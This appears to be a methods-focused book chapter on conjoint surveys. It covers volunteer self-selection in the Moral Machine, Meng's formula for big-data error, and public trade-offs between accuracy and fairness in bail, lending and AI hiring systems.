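*Inside the Moral Machine*, by Awad and Dsouza, reports that the team modeled the website on personality quizzes and built it to encourage sharing. The site crashed half an hour after it opened. In October 2016 it reached the front page of Reddit twice, and later waves of visitors came from news coverage, Japanese Twitter, the Russian social network VK, and YouTube stars who filmed themselves playing. Visitors who came from those videos had already heard someone else reason aloud about the dilemmas.

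Four months after the launch, the team added an optional survey. About 586,000 people, a quarter of all participants, gave demographic information. Only 27% of them were women, and most were in their 20s or 30s and had been to college. The age, sex and education of the other three quarters are unknown.

The researchers looked for signs that this mattered. Among the 492,921 people in the analysis of individual differences, none of six traits (age, education, gender, income, politics and religion) reversed any of the nine preferences. For instance, men and women both preferred to spare women, though women did so more strongly. Effects were similar whether the researchers used all the data, only data from each person's first complete session, or only data from people who took the survey.

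The researchers also reweighted the American sample, counting some respondents more than others so that it matched the population on age, gender, income and education. They divided respondents into 300 cells by these traits and weighted each cell by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Twenty cells had no participants, but these covered less than 4% of the population. The five strongest effects hardly changed and kept their order. The main change was in the small preference for pedestrians over passengers.

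No such correction is obviously right for the whole world. Researchers could count every participant equally, give every country equal weight, or weight countries by population. The first option favors countries where the website was popular, the second gives Luxembourg as much weight as India, and the third lets a few large countries dominate. Awad and colleagues say that each option is justifiable and open to criticism. They mostly treated their participants as representing a narrower "population of interest", people who like technology and may be early buyers of self-driving cars.

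### Random crashes and self-selected people

Randomizing the profiles makes the estimated effect valid for the people who answered, but it does not make those people representative of a wider population. Researchers can address this by selecting participants at random, which the Moral Machine did not do.

To see what can go wrong, suppose a website asks volunteers to choose between AI assistants, some of which remember past conversations. Memory makes younger people 20 points more likely to choose an assistant and older people 10 points less likely. If 80% of the volunteers are young, the AMCE is

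$$0.80\times 20+0.20\times(-10)=+14.$$

If only 35% of the population is young, the population's AMCE is

$$0.35\times 20+0.65\times(-10)=+0.5.$$

The volunteers' answers seem to show a clear public demand for memory, but the effect in the population is close to zero. The assistants were randomized correctly, and each number is correct for its own group.

Reweighting by age can correct this. Each young volunteer counts 0.35/0.80 ≈ 0.44 times and each older one 0.65/0.20 = 3.25 times, which changes +14 to +0.5. But reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. By the formula given earlier for unequal weights, 1,000 volunteers would give only about as much precision as 440 equally weighted ones.

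The repair works only if volunteers feel the same way about memory as people of their own age who did not volunteer. Older people who visit a website about AI may be unusually fond of technology. If memory makes the others 30 points less likely to choose an assistant, and volunteers are a tiny part of the population, the true figure is about

$$0.35\times 20+0.65\times(-30)=-12.5,$$

and the reweighted estimate of +0.5 is badly wrong. The volunteers' own answers cannot reveal the problem, because the people who differ never answered. Adding more traits, as the American analysis did, makes the assumption more believable but doesn't remove it. A 30-year-old graduate who spends her evenings on Reddit may differ from one with the same income who has never heard of it.

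### Why millions of answers do not help

If ten times as many people volunteered in the same proportions, the estimate in this example would still be +14, but with a smaller margin of error. The Moral Machine's 49-point age effect has a standard error of 0.08 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 48.8 to 49.2. That interval reflects only chance variation in the choices of people like those who took part.

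Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the gap between a sample's average answer and the population's:

$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma.$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the population in the sample, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of answers across the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the answer a person would give and whether that person is in the sample. Random sampling keeps $\rho$ very close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people choose for themselves whether to take part.

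Meng's example is the 2016 American presidential election. Using a large political survey, he estimated that $\rho$ was about −0.005 for saying one would vote for Donald Trump. Suppose 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, had answered with that correlation. For a question that divides people about evenly, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the size of the error is

$$0.005\times\sqrt{99}\times 0.5\approx 0.025.$$

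That is 2.5 percentage points, the typical error of a random sample of 400. Very little self-selection is needed to produce an error this large. If half of voters support Trump, and 0.95% of his supporters answer the survey while 1.05% of other voters do, measured support will be 47.5%.

The Moral Machine had about the same number of participants, but it drew them from the whole world. If the population of interest were 2.3 billion people, the same correlation would produce an error of about 8 points, and the 2.3 million answers would be about as accurate as a random sample of 40 people. Nobody knows the correlation for the Moral Machine, which could be smaller or larger than in Meng's example. But the calculation shows that the number of participants is not evidence that the results represent the public.

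Studying how nine contrasts interact, or what people choose in rare combinations, requires a great many answers. The Moral Machine is large enough to supply them for its own participants.

### When volunteers are good enough

Experiments with volunteers often give much the same results as experiments with more representative samples. Mullinix, Leeper and Druckman compared four types of convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, with a sample designed to represent the population. They also compared results from Amazon's Mechanical Turk with the results of 20 experiments on this kind of representative sample. Many of the effects were quite similar.

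Meng's formula helps explain why. For an AMCE, the "answer" is each person's effect, and $\sigma$ is how much those effects vary between people. If everyone reacts to a feature in the same way, $\sigma$ is zero and even a very unusual group of volunteers gives the right result. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *The Generalizability of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimates Across Samples*, likewise argue that whether a result generalizes depends critically on how much effects vary. Volunteers can also give the right result when effects vary, as long as the variation is unrelated to what makes people volunteer.

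Neither condition always holds. In the Swiss citizenship study, the effects estimated from the university sample were often far from those in the real votes. Opinions about immigrants vary a lot, and people at universities are unusual in ways that affect those opinions. I expect many questions about AI to be similar, because enthusiasts and skeptics may react to the same feature in opposite ways.

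We have some direct evidence on whether the Moral Machine's results depended on its use of volunteers. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,129 people in Britain and the United States to choose which of two groups to spare, with a separate question for each of eight contrasts. A survey company recruited participants to match the population on age, gender and ethnicity, although people over 58 were still somewhat underrepresented. Their preferences pointed the same way as those on the website, which suggests that the use of volunteers did not produce the website's results.

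The effect sizes differ, however. In the new survey, 87.7% of people chose to save women over men, which would be an effect of about 75 points on the Moral Machine's scale. On the website, gender had only the seventh-largest effect of nine. This is probably because the survey question mentioned only gender. As in the example of the left-handed politicians, a weak preference can produce a huge majority when the options differ in no other way.

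Bigman and Gray used a paid opt-in panel, which falls between an open website and a probability panel:

| | Open website | Paid opt-in panel | Probability panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people join | They hear about the site and visit it | They sign up to answer surveys for money | Researchers draw them at random and invite them |
| Who is missing | People who never hear of it or don't care about the subject | People who don't do paid surveys | People who ignore or refuse the invitation |
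| What researchers control | Only the weights, afterwards | Quotas for known traits, and weights | Who receives an invitation, and weights |
| Main advantage | Very many answers at little cost | Speed and a reasonable demographic match | Best basis for claims about a population |

A paid panel has an advantage over an open website even when the demographics match. People join a panel for the money, usually long before they know a survey will be about self-driving cars. People visit a website about self-driving cars partly because the subject interests them, so their reasons for taking part are more likely to be related to their answers.

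A probability panel is better still, but it also misses some people. Hartman and Jessee point out in *Generalizing Experimental Results* that comparing convenience samples with even the best surveys tells us nothing about people who never respond to any survey. If those people react differently, both kinds of sample could give the same wrong result.

Awad and colleagues had good reason not to use probability samples, because recruiting them in hundreds of countries would have been extremely difficult. A cheaper compromise is to use the website for the complicated questions and test the most important contrasts on a random sample of perhaps a thousand people in a few countries. Meng's result implies that when the website and the random sample give different results about the public, the random sample should usually get far more weight, even though it is much smaller.

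### The missing option to treat everyone equally

Bigman and Gray's main objection would apply even with better sampling. The Moral Machine made people choose whom to kill, so they had no way to answer that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray gave another 1,223 people from the same panel a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally. For men and women, 97.9% chose it, and for children and elderly people, about 80% did. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every contrast except saving more lives versus fewer.

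In another of their studies, 993 Americans chose which of two kinds of self-driving car should be allowed on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, while the other also considered age, gender and status. Almost 90% chose the first.

Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. Bigman and Gray think the same reasoning applies to the features the website did include.

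In their reply, Awad and colleagues argue that participants could express a preference for equality by ignoring a feature. The two outcomes in every dilemma differed in at least two respects, so someone who thought age irrelevant could decide based on whether the car had to swerve. If millions of people had done this, the effect of age would have been close to zero. That is true, but ignoring a feature can be hard. A participant may believe that a car should ignore age and still choose to save the children when she has to pick one of two groups.

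The two results are therefore compatible. Suppose 20% of people want cars to favor the young and always spare the younger group, while 80% want cars to ignore age but spare the younger group 68% of the time when they have to choose. Together they spare the young about 74.5% of the time, as in the Moral Machine.

The reply's second argument is about the wording of Bigman and Gray's survey, in which the first two options said that the car would "kill" someone, while the third said only that it would treat lives equally. The third option could just as accurately have said that the car would kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had given 843 other people a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions. Most people still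 wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%) and status (84.7%), but for jaywalking, a majority (53.1%) now wanted the car to spare the people who obeyed the law.

Awad and colleagues also published new data from sliders that participants could set after finishing their 13 dilemmas. Each slider showed how much one contrast should matter, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who used the sliders, the most common answer was equal treatment for gender, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and staying on course, but not for species, number of lives, age or obeying the law. The sliders and dilemmas clearly conflicted only on social status, where the same people who had favored executives in the dilemmas asked for equal treatment on the slider.

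The sliders also have weaknesses. They usually started at a position estimated from the person's earlier choices rather than at the midpoint, which may have discouraged people from moving them far. The results were similar when the researchers counted only sliders that people had moved, but the starting point could still have influenced where people moved them. The participants were all volunteers, and only about a quarter of them chose to use the sliders, just after spending 13 screens deciding who should die.

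The evidence on age is mixed, since most people in the panel wanted equal treatment, while the website's participants tended to favor the young when they used sliders. On gender, fitness and status, the two sides' data agree much more than their arguments do. If a carmaker programmed its cars to follow the Moral Machine's positive effects for women, athletes and executives, the cars would apply preferences that most of Bigman and Gray's respondents rejected and that the website's own participants did not usually express when they had a slider.

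A car can also ignore such features, by not trying to detect them. A survey about how cars should behave should therefore offer ignoring them as an answer, preferably worded positively for half the respondents and negatively for the other half.

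## Bail and loan algorithms: how much people weigh fairness

A self-driving car can ignore a pedestrian's sex, but ignoring race works less well for a bank's loan algorithm. Income, savings and address differ between racial groups on average, so the algorithm may still turn away more people of one race who would have repaid. Correcting this usually makes the algorithm somewhat less accurate.

In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) explain why with an invented bank that has ten applicants from a regular group and ten from a group protected by discrimination law. An algorithm estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, and the bank lends to everyone whose estimated chance is above a threshold.

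| Threshold for a loan | Good borrowers approved, regular group | Good borrowers approved, protected group | Mistakes (of 20) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 for everyone | 83% | 60% | 6 | 70% |
| 0.30 for everyone | 83% | 80% | 9 | 55% |
| 0.55 for the regular group, 0.30 for the protected group | 83% | 80% | 7 | 65% |

With the lower threshold, the bank lends to one more good borrower in the protected group, but also to four more people who will default. Separate thresholds reduce accuracy less, but they hold the two groups to different standards, which may be illegal. Two conjoint studies have asked Americans about choices like these, and their results seem at first to conflict.

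### Judges, bank managers and algorithms

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, surveyed 9,030 American adults from a paid opt-in panel, with quotas to match the census. Each respondent read about either bail (whether to jail a defendant before trial) or bank loans, and then compared ten pairs of decision-makers. Some respondents saw only humans, some saw only algorithms, and the rest always saw one of each. They chose one decision-maker from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. A pair in the bail version looked like this, though the numbers here are invented:

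| | Judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant crime rate | 24% | 31% |
| White false positive rate | 18% | 35% |
| Minority false positive rate | 42% | 37% |

In the bail version, the crime rate covered defendants who committed a crime after a mistaken release, and a false positive was a low-risk defendant jailed by mistake. In the loan version, the first row gave the share of borrowers who defaulted, and a false positive was a low-risk applicant refused a loan. The computer drew every number independently, from 10 to 50 for bail and from 0 to 10 for loans.

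Bansak and Paulson measured unfairness as the difference between the two false positive rates, which is 24 points for this judge and 2 for this algorithm. Respondents read in the survey's introduction that unequal rates raise concerns about fairness and racial discrimination, but the table had no row for the difference, so they had to notice it themselves.

Because there are so many possible levels, the table shows the average effect of each additional percentage point on a decision-maker's chance of being chosen, also in percentage points.

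| One more point of | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or loan defaults | −1.1 | −4.3 |
| False positives, minority | −0.8 | −3.6 |
| False positives, white | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Difference between the two false positive rates | −0.2 | −0.8 |

On these figures, respondents value closing a 20-point racial gap in bail decisions only as much as lowering both false positive rates by 3 points. The four effects ranked in the same order for human and algorithmic decision-makers, and that order varied little by respondents' race, party or education.

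Respondents also preferred human decision-makers. When choosing between a human and an algorithm, they chose the human 7.6 percentage points more often for bail and 4.3 points more often for loans, although the figures describing the human and the algorithm were drawn from the same range. A bail algorithm would need a crime rate about 8 points lower than a judge's to be chosen half the time. But about a third of respondents in the bail version believed that real-world algorithms are both fairer and better at preventing crime, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time.

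### Did respondents miss the gap?

The loan results suggest that respondents judged a gap in error rates against white applicants differently from one against minority applicants. The estimate in the last row of the table treats the two gaps as the same, so it may not mean that people care little about equal error rates, even though that is the simplest explanation.

Suppose one bank wrongly refuses 5% of good applicants, both minority and white, while another wrongly refuses 7% of good minority applicants and 3% of good white ones. The second bank's chance of being chosen falls by 2 × 3.6 = 7.2 points for the extra minority refusals, rises by 2 × 2.6 = 5.2 for the fewer white refusals, and falls by 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 for the gap between the groups, a net drop of 5.2 points. If the second bank's two rates were swapped, the net drop would be only 1.2 points.

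Respondents penalized a gap against minority applicants about four times as heavily (1.3 per point) as an equal gap against white applicants (0.3). The survey contained equal numbers of both kinds of gap, so the figure of 0.8 is the average of the two. As with the women candidates, a more realistic mix of profiles would change the estimate. We can't tell from these numbers whether respondents disliked the inequality itself or simply thought it worse to wrong a minority applicant. Bansak and Paulson favor the second interpretation.

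People may also have failed to do the subtraction. To compare two decision-makers on fairness, they had to do two subtractions and compare the results, whereas they could read the crime rates directly. Bansak and Paulson looked for signs of this by comparing people who spent more and less time on the survey, and people with and without a college degree. The effect of the gap was almost identical in all these groups. This counts against a careless minority having diluted the result, but the groups would also look alike if hardly anyone did the arithmetic.

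Better evidence comes from the respondents who later named equal false positive rates as their top priority. They had the most reason to look for the gap in those rates, yet even among them it generally had the weakest effect of the four. A natural next test would show half the respondents an extra row with the gap already calculated.

Bansak and Paulson acknowledge that "crime rate" is a more alarming label than "false positive rate", which could also have made the first row seem more important.

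### When direct answers and choices disagree

After the ten pairs, respondents ranked three goals by importance. In the bail version, 54% put a low crime rate first, 26% chose equal false positive rates across races, and 20% chose low false positive rates. The figures for loans were 58%, 24% and 18%. Bansak and Paulson conclude that respondents overstated their concern for fairness, perhaps because they support it more in principle than in practice or gave the socially approved answer.

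The two methods agree about first place, though, and disagree only about the order of the other two goals. One ordinary reason for direct answers to differ from choices is that people who rate goals one by one don't have to give anything up, so they can rate everything as important. In *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy*, physicians rated seven considerations directly and also chose between imaginary prescriptions. Each consideration got between 13% and 16% of the total weight in the direct ratings, but the safety of the fetus got 71% in the choices.

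Social approval also fails to explain the results of a survey of European job seekers reported in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026). The 795 people in the analysis chose between schemes for sharing personal data, such as their ethnicity, so that auditors could check hiring algorithms for bias. They then ranked the schemes' seven attributes directly. The table shows three attributes' shares of total importance.

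| Attribute | Direct ranking | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 7.8% | 23.6% |
| Fairness objective | 12.0% | 19.2% |
| Privacy protection | 19.1% | 15.1% |

The payment result is what we would expect if people dislike admitting that a $5 gift card affects them. But fairness mattered more in the choices than in the direct ranking, which is the reverse of what Bansak and Paulson found.

Even this doesn't show that job seekers care more about equality than they admit, because an attribute gets a high importance score whenever its levels affect people's choices, whichever level they prefer. The levels of the "fairness objective" were selecting the most qualified candidates, treating demographic groups similarly, and treating similar individuals similarly. When He and colleagues asked about each objective separately, selecting the most qualified was the most popular.

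### Putting the trade-off in front of people

Mourali and colleagues made fairness much harder to overlook. In 2023, they recruited 1,975 Americans, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, and asked each of them to make 12 choices between the same two kinds of algorithm for lending, insurance or healthcare. An "equal treatment" algorithm ignores group membership and is more accurate, while an "equal impact" algorithm gives up some accuracy to make errors more equal across groups. They randomly varied the situation, including how much accuracy the equal impact algorithm lost and how badly the equal treatment algorithm disadvantaged women, people of color or people with disabilities.

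Respondents chose equal impact 53.5% of the time. The table shows how that share depended on the two attributes with the largest effects.

| | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost under equal impact | 65% | 56% | 39% |
| Extra errors for the disadvantaged group under equal treatment | 47% | 53% | 61% |

No other factor in the table changed the choice by more than 4 points. Respondents chose equal impact slightly more often when the disadvantaged group was people of color or when a refusal had severe consequences. The scarcity of the loan or treatment made no detectable difference.

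In this study, respondents were told the size of the disadvantage but had to work out the difference in accuracy by comparing the two algorithms' rates. Accuracy still had the larger effect. Increasing the difference in accuracy from 5% to 20% lowered support for equal impact by 25 points (first row of the table), while the same increase in the disadvantage raised support by 14 points (second row).

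The survey's phrase "20% more likely to be misclassified than men" was ambiguous. If an algorithm makes 10 mistakes per 100 men, it could make 12 per 100 women (20% more) or 30 (20 percentage points more). Mourali and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, about loans only, that gave counts instead of percentages. In one version, equal treatment wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, while equal impact wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in each group. The 594 participants first had to pass a comprehension test.

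The results were even clearer. As the accuracy loss grew from 2 to 15 points, the estimated probability of choosing equal impact fell from 83% to 15%. As the gap between women and men grew from 4 to 20 points, it rose from 29% to 73%. (The researchers dropped the condition with a 20-point loss because a typing error had told some participants that an algorithm wrongly refused 917% of applicants.)

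In the main experiment, the estimated probability of choosing equal impact differed widely by party, at 66% for Democrats, 54% for independents and 33% for Republicans. Democrats preferred equal impact except when it lowered accuracy by 20 points. Republicans preferred equal treatment except when equal impact lowered accuracy by only 5 points, when they were evenly split.

This partisan split may not contradict Bansak and Paulson, who found broad agreement across parties, because the parties in the main experiment differed mostly in how much they supported equal impact to begin with. A given loss of accuracy reduced that support by about as much among Republicans as among Democrats, although Republicans reacted less to the size of the disadvantage. Bansak and Paulson measured only how strongly people react to changes in the numbers, and their profiles had no labels such as "equal impact"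 for partisans to like or dislike. Americans have argued for decades about whether equality means equal treatment or equal results, so part of the split may be a reaction to the names of the algorithms.

Stating the trade-off openly doesn't always produce support for fairness either. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) described the options in words. In its hiring scenario, participants could choose a system that strongly favors brunettes but is otherwise correct, a "highly incorrect" system with no such bias, or one of two options in between. Most people chose one of the two more accurate options: 80% for prison sentences, 78% for medical insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for hiring. However, the only option with no bias was a system that hardly anyone would want to use. Many participants also regarded a biased result as an inaccurate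 one, so they may not have seen fairness and accuracy as separate goals.

### Importance depends on the range shown

A researcher can change which attribute looks most important by changing the range of its levels. One common measure of an attribute's importance is its effect per point multiplied by the width of its range. In the bail experiment, crime rates ran from 10% to 50%, and the gap between the races could be anything from 0 to 40 points:

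$$\text{crime rate: } 1.1\times 40=44, \qquad \text{gap: } 0.2\times 40=8.$$

Suppose the crime rates had run only from 10% to 15%, perhaps because real judges differ no more than that. If each point had the same effect as before, the importance of the crime rate would be

$$1.1\times 5=5.5,$$

which is less than the 8 for the gap. A headline could then say that people care more about racial fairness than about crime, though nobody's values had changed.

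In fact, the effect of each point may also depend on the range. The ranges in the loan version were a quarter as wide as in the bail version, and each point had roughly four times the effect. Over the full range, the results are strikingly similar:

| Effect of moving across the full range | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or loan defaults | 44 | 43 |
| False positives, minority | 32 | 36 |
| False positives, white | 24 | 26 |
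| Difference between the two | 8 | 8 |

Respondents probably judged each number against the others they had seen. A default rate of 9% looks bad when the worst possible is 10%, while a crime rate of 19% looks good when others reach 50%. This is more likely than people caring four times as much about one point of loan defaults as about one point of crime, because it would be odd for that same ratio to hold for all four rows. If so, even the effects per point apply only to surveys with similar ranges. The two versions also concerned different decisions, so a proper test would vary the range for a single decision.

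Market researchers have known about related problems for decades. Wittink, Krishnamurthi and Reibstein (1990), in *The Effect of Differences in the Number of Attribute Levels*, found that adding intermediate levels can make an attribute seem more important even when its range stays the same. De Wilde, Cooke and Janiszewski (2008) note in *Attentional Contrast During Sequential Judgments* that people would ideally respond to the range of levels and not to their number, but several studies have found that they respond to both. People also respond to units. According to *Tipping the scale*, they see larger differences in exercise time when it is given in minutes rather than hours, and this shifts their choices toward options that do well on exercise time. An extra 20 wrongful refusals per thousand applicants might likewise sound worse than an extra 2%.

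### Using the results to design a lending system

A designer should therefore ask how much accuracy people would give up to close a gap of a given size, rather than conclude from the ranking that fairness comes last. The second experiment by Mourali and colleagues allows a rough estimate. With a 20-point gap, their model implies that a typical participant would choose equal impact about 62% of the time if it lowered accuracy by 10 points, and about 31% of the time if it lowered accuracy by 15. Either choice would be equally likely at a loss of about 12 points.

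In Bansak and Paulson's study, the corresponding figure is the rise in loan defaults that would cancel out the benefit of closing a gap against minority applicants. A 10-point gap reduces support for a bank by 10 × 1.3 = 13 percentage points, as do about 3 extra percentage points of defaults.

| Gap closed | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy (Mourali and colleagues) | Largest acceptable rise in defaults (Bansak and Paulson) |
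|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 4 to 5 points | 1 point |
| 10 points | 8 points | 3 points |
| 20 points | 12 points | Outside the range tested |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because accuracy counts mistakes among all applicants and the default rate counts only people who received loans. The samples also differ, and one study named the algorithms while the other left respondents to find the gap. Still, both studies suggest that the average respondent would approve of closing a 10-point gap if accuracy or the default rate worsened by only 1 or 2 points. Neither study suggests approval if the loss is 12 points. At 5 points, the answer depends on how the researcher presents the choice, so a designer who claims public support in either direction is overstating the evidence. Many Republicans would object to closing the gap even if the loss were small.

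Respondents in both studies preferred the system with the smaller gap when accuracy and everything else were equal.

A small effect in a survey also doesn't mean the public will tolerate a biased system once someone points out the bias. In 2020, Californians voted down a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, after a campaign costing about $10 million had portrayed the algorithms as discriminatory. Voters therefore didn't have to work out the disparity themselves, but we can't tell from the result how many of them the argument persuaded.

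Bansak and Paulson add that policymakers have moral and possibly legal reasons to consider fairness even if the public gives it little weight. Their survey asked members of the public which decision-maker they would prefer in general, and most had no bail hearing or loan application of their own at stake.

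## AI in hiring: what job seekers trade for a human decision

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt asked 1,919 job seekers in the United States about systems that would judge their own applications. The respondents came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and three quarters said that AI had evaluated them before.

In one task, respondents chose which of two hiring systems they would prefer to be evaluated by. In System A, an AI decided alone, gave no explanation, and wrongly rejected about 10% of qualified applicants. In System B, an AI made suggestions, a human decided, and applicants got a "meaningful explanation", but about 30% of qualified applicants were wrongly rejected. Both systems let applicants request a human evaluation from the start (the opt-out) and have a human review a rejection (the appeal). Neither had an independent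 bias audit. Choosing System B therefore meant accepting three times the risk of a wrongful rejection in exchange for a human decision and an explanation.

### Which features changed the choices

The table shows the AMCE of each feature in percentage points.

| Change to the system | Effect |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides (instead of AI alone) | +28.7 |
| AI screens and a human decides among those who pass (instead of AI alone) | +25.7 |
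| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| Appeal | +15.6 |
| Opt-out | +12.9 |
| Explanation | +12.8 |
| Bias audit | +6.8 |

If these effects add together, respondents should choose System B in the task above about 63% of the time. It gains 28.7 points for the human and 12.8 for the explanation but loses 28.5 for the extra errors, which leaves it 13 points above an even split.

Removing respondents who rushed, or who failed to notice that the error rate varied, changed every effect by less than one point. Respondents also rated how acceptable each system was, and the features ranked in a similar order. But people can choose a system, or apply to an employer that uses it, without approving of it. On five-point scales, respondents' intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24, while their belief that such employers have the right to decide this way averaged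 2.85.

### Do people want appeals because they fix mistakes?

Wang and colleagues wanted to know why applicants value features such as the appeal. One explanation is that an appeal can reverse a mistake. Another is that it shows respect, because the employer is willing to listen. Older experiments on fairness give the second explanation some support. In some of them, people judged a procedure fairer if they could give their views, even when it was too late to change the decision.

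The two explanations predict different relationships between the error rate and the appeal's effect. A qualified applicant is three times as likely to need an appeal when the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified people as when it rejects 10%. If the appeal's effect were proportional to the error rate and averaged 15.6 points, it would be about 8 points at the lowest error rate and 23 at the highest, a rise of roughly 16 points. The measured rise was 0.1 points.

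The size of the effect at the lowest error rate is also hard to explain by error correction alone. Each percentage point of wrongful rejections changed the choice by about 1.4 points, so an appeal that reversed every mistake of a system with a 10% error rate should be worth about 14 points. Respondents valued an appeal at 15 points without knowing whether it would reverse any mistakes. This calculation is rough because it treats the averages as one typical person's preferences and assumes that each percentage point of error matters as much between 10% and zero as between 30% and 10%.

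### How to show that a difference is negligible

A rise of 0.1 points is not statistically significant, but, as with the tests for carryover, that alone would be poor evidence that nothing changed. Rainey (2014), in *Arguing for a Negligible Effect*, recommends checking which effects the data can rule out.

An equivalence test can show that a difference is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, then tests whether the data can reject differences at least that large in either direction. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives the example of researchers who tire people out by having them carry heavy boxes and need to show that this doesn't change their mood. The two groups' average moods differ by 0.32 points, and the researchers consider anything under 0.5 too small to matter. With 15 people per group, the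 90% confidence interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the true difference could be zero or large enough to matter. With 200 per group and the same averages, the interval runs from about −0.50 to −0.14, just inside the bound, so the researchers can conclude that there is a difference but it is too small to matter.

Wang and colleagues set their bound at 5 points in a plan they published before examining the data. A feature passed if the 90% confidence interval for the change in its effect, as errors rose from 10% to 30%, lay entirely between −5 and +5 points. They used a 90% interval because the procedure has two tests, one for each end, each with a 5% chance of a false positive.

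| Feature | Change in its effect (points) | 90% interval | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.1 | −2.0 to 2.2 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.5 | −1.6 to 2.6 | Yes |
| Explanation | +1.0 | −1.1 to 3.0 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +1.2 | −0.9 to 3.2 | Yes |
| Human decision | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 | No |

The appeal and the opt-out would also have passed with a bound of 3 points. The evidence is weaker for the bias audit, because a 5-point bound is wide for a feature worth only about 7 points. The interval for the audit includes a rise of 3.2 points, nearly half the audit's value at the lowest error rate.

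A human decision raised how often respondents chose a system by 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. If people wanted a human to correct the AI's errors, we would expect this effect to grow with the error rate, but it was smallest at 30%. That drop doesn't show that people want humans less when AI makes more mistakes. The published averages imply that, at a 10% error rate, respondents chose systems with a human about 74% of the time and AI-only systems about 45%. At 30%, the figures were about 44% and 20%. The gap in points shrank, but the odds of choosing a system with a human stayed a little over three times the odds of choosing one without, and the change was not significant in a model based on odds (p = 0.21). We can't tell from these data whether points or odds better reflect how people feel.

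### Other explanations for the flat result

Fu and Slough (2024), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms*, study when researchers can infer a motive from an interaction. They show that when the outcome is a choice, an interaction can appear even if the supposed motive plays no part, as may be the case for the human decision, and that a missing interaction can't rule out a motive. Their proofs concern differences between kinds of respondents, but the reasoning also applies to differences between error rates.

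People might still value an appeal for correcting errors if the displayed error rate changes how well they expect the appeal to work. Suppose they think that appeals reverse 60% of wrongful rejections at a careful company with a 10% error rate, but only 20% at a careless one with a 30% error rate. An appeal would then save 6 of every 100 qualified applicants at either company, so people who care only about correcting mistakes would value it equally at both. The profiles never stated how often appeals succeed, so respondents had to guess. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than the table indicated.

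Self-interest is another possible explanation. Most people who apply for a popular job don't get it even when nobody makes a mistake, and an appeal gives them a second chance. The value of an appeal to them may depend mostly on how many people apply, which the table didn't show.

Respondents may also have counted the good features in each column without considering how they fit together. Consistent with this, the opt-out (a right to request a human evaluation) was worth the same, to within 2 points, whether or not a human was already making the decision. It should have been worth less when a human was, although it could still spare the applicant the AI's screening or suggestions. Perhaps people value having the option, or perhaps they just saw the word "Available" and counted it as an advantage.

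The paper's cautious conclusion is that the results are "consistent with" applicants valuing procedure partly for its own sake. The evidence does count against the simplest error-correction explanation, in which applicants believe the displayed error rate, expect appeals to reverse a fixed share of mistakes, and value appeals only for that reason. But the experiment covered only error rates from 10% to 30%, so we don't know whether applicants would still care about an appeal if the system wrongly rejected one qualified person in a thousand.

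A follow-up experiment could include such a system and tell only some respondents how often appeals succeed, using the design by Acharya and colleagues described earlier. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, propose adding a separate group who guess a missing fact about the profiles instead of choosing between them. In their study of American mayoral candidates, much of the effect of a candidate's race came from what respondents assumed about party, but little of the effect of political experience did. In a hiring study, the extra group could guess how many wrongful rejections an appeal would reverse at each error rate. If their guesses fell sharply as errors rose, the flat result would be much weaker evidence against error correction. The method needs strong assumptions about how guesses relate to choices, which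 randomization can't guarantee.

### Asking the people the system will judge

*The future of artificial intelligence at work* (2021), a review by Langer and Landers, distinguishes people subject to automated decisions from people who only observe them. Applicants are the right people to ask which hiring systems applicants would accept, since they have to live with the result. But their answers leave out other people's interests. The table had no row for unqualified people hired by mistake, and its appeals were free and immediate. In practice, an employer would have to pay for the reviews, and other applicants might have to wait while they were done.

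The preference for a human was much larger here than in the bail and loan study by Bansak and Paulson, where it was less than 8 points. People may want a human more when their own future is at stake, but this comparison can't establish that, because the two studies also differed in the kind of decision and the other rows in the table, and Wang and colleagues had no observers to compare with their applicants. A better test would randomly assign people to choose a system either for themselves or for a stranger.

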